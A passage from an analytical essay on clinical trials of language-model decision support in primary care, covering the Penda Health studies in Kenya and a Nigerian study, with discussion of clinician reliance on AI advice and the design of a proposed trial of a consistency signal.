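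Clinicians do seem to learn in this way. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied an AI tool at Penda Health, the network of Kenyan clinics where Agweyu and colleagues later ran their trial. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which its first check raised a serious alert fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end. Among clinicians without the tool, whose notes it checked silently, the share stayed at 45% to 50%.

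Keeping each clinician in one group for the whole trial prevents this kind of leak but not others. Colleagues talk, and shifts change during a patient's visit. Agweyu and colleagues had to exclude 306 patients whom clinicians from both groups had seen, and an error in the record system briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the AI. In the earlier study, one clinician said that AI users' better notes had influenced colleagues who didn't have the AI.

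Randomising whole clinics would put colleagues who share a building in the same group. But the trial had only 16 clinics, and with eight in each group, one group could easily end up with the clinics in sicker neighbourhoods. The design effect, which Agweyu and colleagues assumed to be 1.5, would rise to about 4.3 if patients at one clinic were as alike as patients of one clinician. Penda's clinicians also work at more than one clinic, so habits could still have spread between the groups.

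### What trial reports should say about the people using the AI

To judge a trial of AI advice, readers need to know what clinicians saw and what they did with it. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, 14 items that researchers should report in addition to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Several cover human use, including what the AI's output was, what expertise and training clinicians needed to understand it, and how they used it in their decisions. Researchers should also report any gap between intended and actual use, and analyse the AI's errors or explain why they didn't.

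One of the guideline's examples resembles a consistency signal. If software gives the likelihood of skin cancer as a percentage, the report should state how clinicians acted on it, for instance by removing the lesion when the figure was above 80%. For a signal such as "9 of 10 runs agreed", researchers would have to report what they told clinicians to do when nine runs agreed and when six did.

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents a similar list, DECIDE-AI, for early studies of AI in clinical use, with 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. According to the list, as reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, researchers should describe the intended users and where the system will fit into care, and could mention in the abstract which human factors they evaluated. The list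 leaves out trust because, according to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, there is no commonly accepted way to measure trust in a clinical AI.

CONSORT-AI doesn't prescribe a measure of reliance, so researchers can describe in detail how clinicians used the AI's output without giving readers the data to calculate how often clinicians followed wrong advice.

### The Kenyan trial

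Agweyu and colleagues tested AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o inside the clinics' electronic record system. It checked what the clinical officer typed and added comments automatically. A green mark meant that it had found no problem in the officer's notes or plan, yellow meant a minor issue and red meant a critical one. The colours didn't show how stable the AI's comment was or how likely it was to be right.

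Between April and July 2025, 52 officers worked with the tool and 51 without it. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and a panel of family physicians decided which patients had had a treatment failure. Neither the callers nor the panel knew who had been in which group. Treatment failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. The main outcome therefore combined a measure of patients' health with a judgement about the quality of their care.

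| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or admission to hospital | 14 | 17 |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Median patient satisfaction (out of 5) | 4 | 4 |

The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). In absolute terms, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Independent reviewers found no serious event that the AI had caused.

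Agweyu and colleagues sized the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic. By the same kind of calculation, they would have needed about 40,000 patients for a good chance of detecting a ratio of 0.77. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

In a review of 2,000 consultations, officers with AI were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), an appropriate treatment plan (1.71) and a comprehensive note (1.68). But particular decisions changed little. Officers with AI prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% for officers without it. They also made slightly fewer new diagnoses of high blood pressure and started treatment slightly less often, although chance could explain both of these differences. Spending on antibiotics, however, fell by about $0.15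 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

Although the median consultation took 11 minutes both with and without AI, consultations with AI tended to be slightly longer, probably by less than a minute. That is reassuring for the fourth premise, but time was the only measure of workload among the trial's outcomes, so an officer might have finished in the same time and felt more harried.

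### How the adjusted result can favour AI when the raw rates don't

Patients with AI had slightly more treatment failures, yet the adjusted ratio suggests that AI reduced them. This can happen if the AI group had more patients at clinics where failures are common. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) |
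| Clinic with healthier patients | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 112 of 5,000 (2.24%) | 110 of 5,000 (2.20%) |

AI cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic. But pooling the clinics' results shows slightly more failures with AI, because three-fifths of the AI group went to the clinic with sicker patients. Comparing patients within each clinic shows the benefit.

The imbalance in the real trial was often larger. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and 24 saw one without it. At another, 90 saw an officer with AI and 585 saw one without it. Agweyu and colleagues assigned officers in small blocks but don't describe any balancing within clinics. They don't explain why the ratio changed direction, so the clinics are only the most likely reason. Their model also allowed for differences between officers. A few busy officers with many failures can raise a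 group's raw rate a lot, but they affect an estimate less if it treats each officer as one of a sample.

The adjusted ratio is probably the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model and on only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is much weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.

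### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

Researchers can judge care by process measures (what the clinician did, such as ordering a test), by expert ratings or by what happens to patients, and the three often give different results. The experts who rated the Kenyan notes could see only what the officer had written. The AI had commented on the same text, and officers could copy its suggestions into the record. If the software suggests "consider heart failure" and the doctor adds those words to the breathless woman's notes, a reviewer may reasonably rate the notes higher, but the patient benefits only if somebody orders the scan.

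Treatment can improve without a measurable change in patient outcomes. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, points out that many conditions in primary care get better by themselves. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the AI prevented roughly seven treatment errors per 100 visits. If one such error in 50 led to a treatment failure within two weeks, preventing the seven would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.86%, and a trial would need over 400,000 patients to detect the difference.

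Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of the quality of care. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received a drug that reviewers considered inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate drugs (12.3%). Perhaps the first group had wanted antibiotics and got them. If so, software that reduces needless antibiotic prescribing could improve care but also lead more patients to visit another clinic, which researchers might count as a failure.

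### A thousand serious alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also had the panel review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (about 92%), neutral in 40 and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. It then judged whether the officer had followed the advice and whether that response was clinically justified. A diagram in the paper gives the breakdown:

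| What the officer did with the advice | Alerts | Response judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |
| All alerts | 1,000 | 284 (28%) |

By the panel's standard, the officers mostly erred by relying too little on the advice. They rejected it without good reason 214 times and followed it fully without good reason only 15 times, partly because bad advice was rare. An officer who followed every red alert would have accepted 42 poor recommendations and 918 sound ones.

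A consistency signal could have helped little by warning officers about poor advice, because even a perfect signal would have flagged only the 42 poor recommendations, and officers seem to have followed few of those in full. If the signal helped, it would mostly have been by persuading officers to act on good advice they would otherwise have ignored, which a red light had already failed to do in many cases.

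But the figures may exaggerate the problem. Advice can be "safe and appropriate" without being better than what the officer had planned. For example, Penda had set up the tool to treat missing vital signs as a serious problem. Advice to measure them is safe, but a patient with a sore toe may lose nothing if the officer ignores it. An alert could also contain several suggestions, and an officer who acted on only the important one would presumably count as having partly followed the alert.

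The panel also knew what the AI had recommended when it judged the response. It almost always found following the advice justified and departing from it unjustified. Those verdicts could be correct, since most of the advice was good, but knowing the advice could also have swayed the reviewers. An officer may also have had an unrecorded reason for departing from the advice, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test or had already gone home.

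These counts can't be used to calculate RAIR and RSR because they don't show whether the officer's original plan was right. The review also covers only red alerts, so it leaves out visits where the AI showed green but something was wrong.

### The earlier study in the same clinics

Korom and colleagues had found clear reductions in errors with an almost identical tool. They report 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025, although their two groups add up to 39,579. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the AI, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits.

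In the first month, clinicians with the AI tool left almost as many serious problems unresolved as clinicians without it. Penda then appointed colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool and coached clinicians individually. It also told each clinician how often their visits ended with a red alert still showing and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at about 40% among those without it.

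| Reduction in errors with AI (95% confidence interval) | First month | With active encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The encouragement, which Korom and colleagues conclude was crucial, probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The intervals for treatment errors imply a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between the two periods, and the effect on tests was, if anything, larger in the first month. Penda also improved the software during that month. Some advice had been arriving too late to use, so engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds.

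Ranking clinicians by their red alerts risks rewarding them without improving care, because a clinician can clear an alert either by treating the patient better or by writing a note that satisfies the software. Korom and colleagues found a 13% reduction in treatment errors when physicians rated the visits, but reductions of 19% and 22% when two language models did. They acknowledge that the difference may be because a language model had also been checking the clinicians' notes.

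The benefit came with longer visits. Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with AI and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the tool had run many times. In the later trial, where Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, the median visit lengths were equal. The two studies may have measured time differently, but it would make sense for advice to add little time when clinicians often ignored it.

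In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered.

The study ended on 18 April 2025, and the later trial began on 22 April. The study included 106 clinicians and the trial 103, so many probably took part in both. If the trial assigned clinicians without regard to their group in the study, roughly half of its comparison group could have just spent weeks using the AI. Many would also have used a previous version, which Penda introduced in 2024. Since AI users seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes, the trial may have compared clinicians who had the AI with clinicians who had recently learned from it, which would make its estimate of the benefit too small.

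The earlier study also includes figures for visits with a green mark, which the later review left out. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits where the tool's final check of the diagnosis was red, and still found one in 20.5% of visits where it was green. Some of the errors in green-marked visits may reflect the raters' judgement, since they agreed only modestly on what counted as an error.

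Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, however many problems the system misses. They offer no data, but the idea is plausible. It is hard to study because when a clinician sees a green mark and stops looking, the error is recorded as an ordinary missed diagnosis. A message such as "10 of 10 runs agreed" could reassure clinicians in the same way.

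Some clinicians noticed that the advice was unstable even though nothing flagged it. One complained that the tool sometimes kept changing its approach to treatment. The tool ran again whenever the clinician finished a section of the record, so some of the changes may have been sensible responses to new information, but the clinician had no way to tell those from random variation.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded this study, and several of its employees were co-authors. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial, and OpenAI contributed computing credits and technical guidance.

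### Physicians who examined the same patients

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in the city of Kano, Nigeria. A health worker examined each of 660 patients, wrote a plan, and revised it after receiving a language model's comments. A physician then independently examined the same patient, provided the actual care, and rated both plans without knowing which was the revised one.

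This design compares each patient's revised plan with the original plan for the same patient, so contamination and differences between clinics don't matter. But because nobody carried out the plans, the study can show only whether the AI improved decisions about real patients, not whether the patients would have recovered better. Health workers may also have decided differently from usual, since no patient was pressing them for a drug and no mistake could hurt anyone.

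The health workers said after 95% of visits that the AI's advice had helped them provide better care, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. They reported an error by the AI in only 0.5% of visits, perhaps because they had to explain any error in writing. But in a survey at the end of their time in the study, 10 of 18 agreed that the AI had made errors.

The physicians saw much less improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones, a difference of 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −2 to 4). Revised plans left out a needed drug slightly less often but included more tests that the physicians thought useless. Laboratory results support that judgement, since only one of the 27 anaemia tests that health workers added because of the AI's comments came back positive.

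Abaluck and colleagues then had GPT-5 sort the AI's recommendations, of which there were nearly four per patient, by whether they would bring the plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would have done so, 35% would have moved the plan further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. Health workers followed 34% of all recommendations. Their choices can be worked out from the averages in the paper:

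| Subject of the recommendation | Followed, if it brought the plan closer to the physician's | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Patient's history and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

Overall, health workers could barely tell helpful recommendations from unhelpful ones. If we treat each recommendation as a case, the equivalents of RAIR and RSR add up to 1.04, while random choice would give 1. The workers did noticeably better with prescriptions and advice to patients. They chose almost at random which recommendations about laboratory tests to follow, and because most of those recommendations were unhelpful, the changes they made did slightly more harm than good.

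These figures treat the physician's plan as correct, which it won't always have been, and they depend on GPT-5's sorting. A consistency signal might still have been more useful here than in Kenya, since over a third of the recommendations were wrong by this standard. But it would have helped only if it separated good recommendations from bad ones, and missing information may have made some of the bad ones consistent. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its recommendations about tests improved, but it still made more than one unhelpful recommendation per patient.

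Three academic physicians who had only the notes reviewed 59 patients, with two reviewers for each, and found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the same patients found errors only 4 points less often, a reduction that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had picked these patients because the first ratings were unusually bad or had changed a lot, so neither figure applies to patients in general.

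Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to address it, and the academic reviewers gave more credit for this than the physicians on site did. The reviewers may have been right, since they had more training and untreated high blood pressure does harm over the years. But the physicians may have known that a particular patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The study can't settle who was right, but it shows that whether reviewers find a benefit can depend on whether they have met the patient.

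Newer models have surpassed those in all three studies. The Kenyan clinics used GPT-4o, and the Nigerian study ran in the first half of 2025 with a model the paper doesn't name. A better model would probably give more helpful recommendations in Nigeria. In Kenya, reviewers already considered about 92% of the advice in serious alerts safe, so a better model would help less there unless clinicians also acted on more of the advice.

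### A live trial of the signal itself

To test a consistency signal with real patients, researchers would give two groups of clinicians the same advice from the same software but show the consistency label to only one group. In its place on the screen, the other group could see a fixed reminder to check the answer. A difference between the groups would then be hard to attribute merely to being prompted to think. Shuffled labels are useful in a vignette study but would be hard to justify here because they could harm a patient.

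The software would calculate the label for every patient but hide it from the comparison group, much as Penda ran its alerts silently. Researchers could then test whether seeing the label makes wrong advice with high agreement more persuasive by comparing how clinicians in the two groups respond to it. The trial would be worth starting only if a silent run beforehand showed that the label distinguishes right from wrong answers for these patients.

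Randomising clinicians within each clinic would avoid the imbalance of the Kenyan trial. Contamination should be less of a problem than in a trial of the AI itself, because a clinician can pass on a lesson about antibiotics but can't tell colleagues the label for a future patient. General wariness of the AI could still spread between colleagues.

To measure reliance, the record system would save the clinician's plan before showing the advice. When the two conflict, a physician who has seen neither the advice nor the label could examine the patient, as in Nigeria, and decide which was right. That physician would have to step in if the plan was dangerous, which would spoil the comparison of outcomes. The trial could re-examine a random half of these patients to measure reliance and leave that half out of the comparison.

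Such a trial would be large but possible. Suppose the AI contradicts the clinician's plan in a quarter of consultations, and the clinician is right and the AI wrong in 5% of all consultations. To detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of clinicians who switch to that wrong advice when the label is shown, a trial with a design effect of 1.5 would need about 46,000 patients and 5,800 re-examinations. At the pace of the Kenyan trial, that would take over a year.

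Researchers should time consultations separately for high and low agreement, count the extra tests that clinicians order, and ask all clinicians how much effort they felt they made, including those who ignore the label. If ten runs cost ten times as much as one, the signal would raise the cost per patient in Kenya from $0.04 to $0.40, which is more than the saving on antibiotics. Penda's tool also slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and ten runs per answer would multiply the number of requests.

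Penda rewarded clinicians for clearing red alerts, which made sense when most of the advice was good. In a trial of a consistency signal, the same reward would push clinicians to follow advice even when the label gives them reason to doubt it. Both groups should get the same coaching, and no clinician should rank higher simply for agreeing with the AI.

The trial should measure treatment failures and serious events mainly to check for harm. Even 46,000 patients would be barely enough to detect an odds ratio of 0.77, and a label on the advice will probably help patients less than the advice itself. The model may also change before a trial of this length ends. Researchers would have to use one version throughout, or check the label again on new cases each time the model changed.
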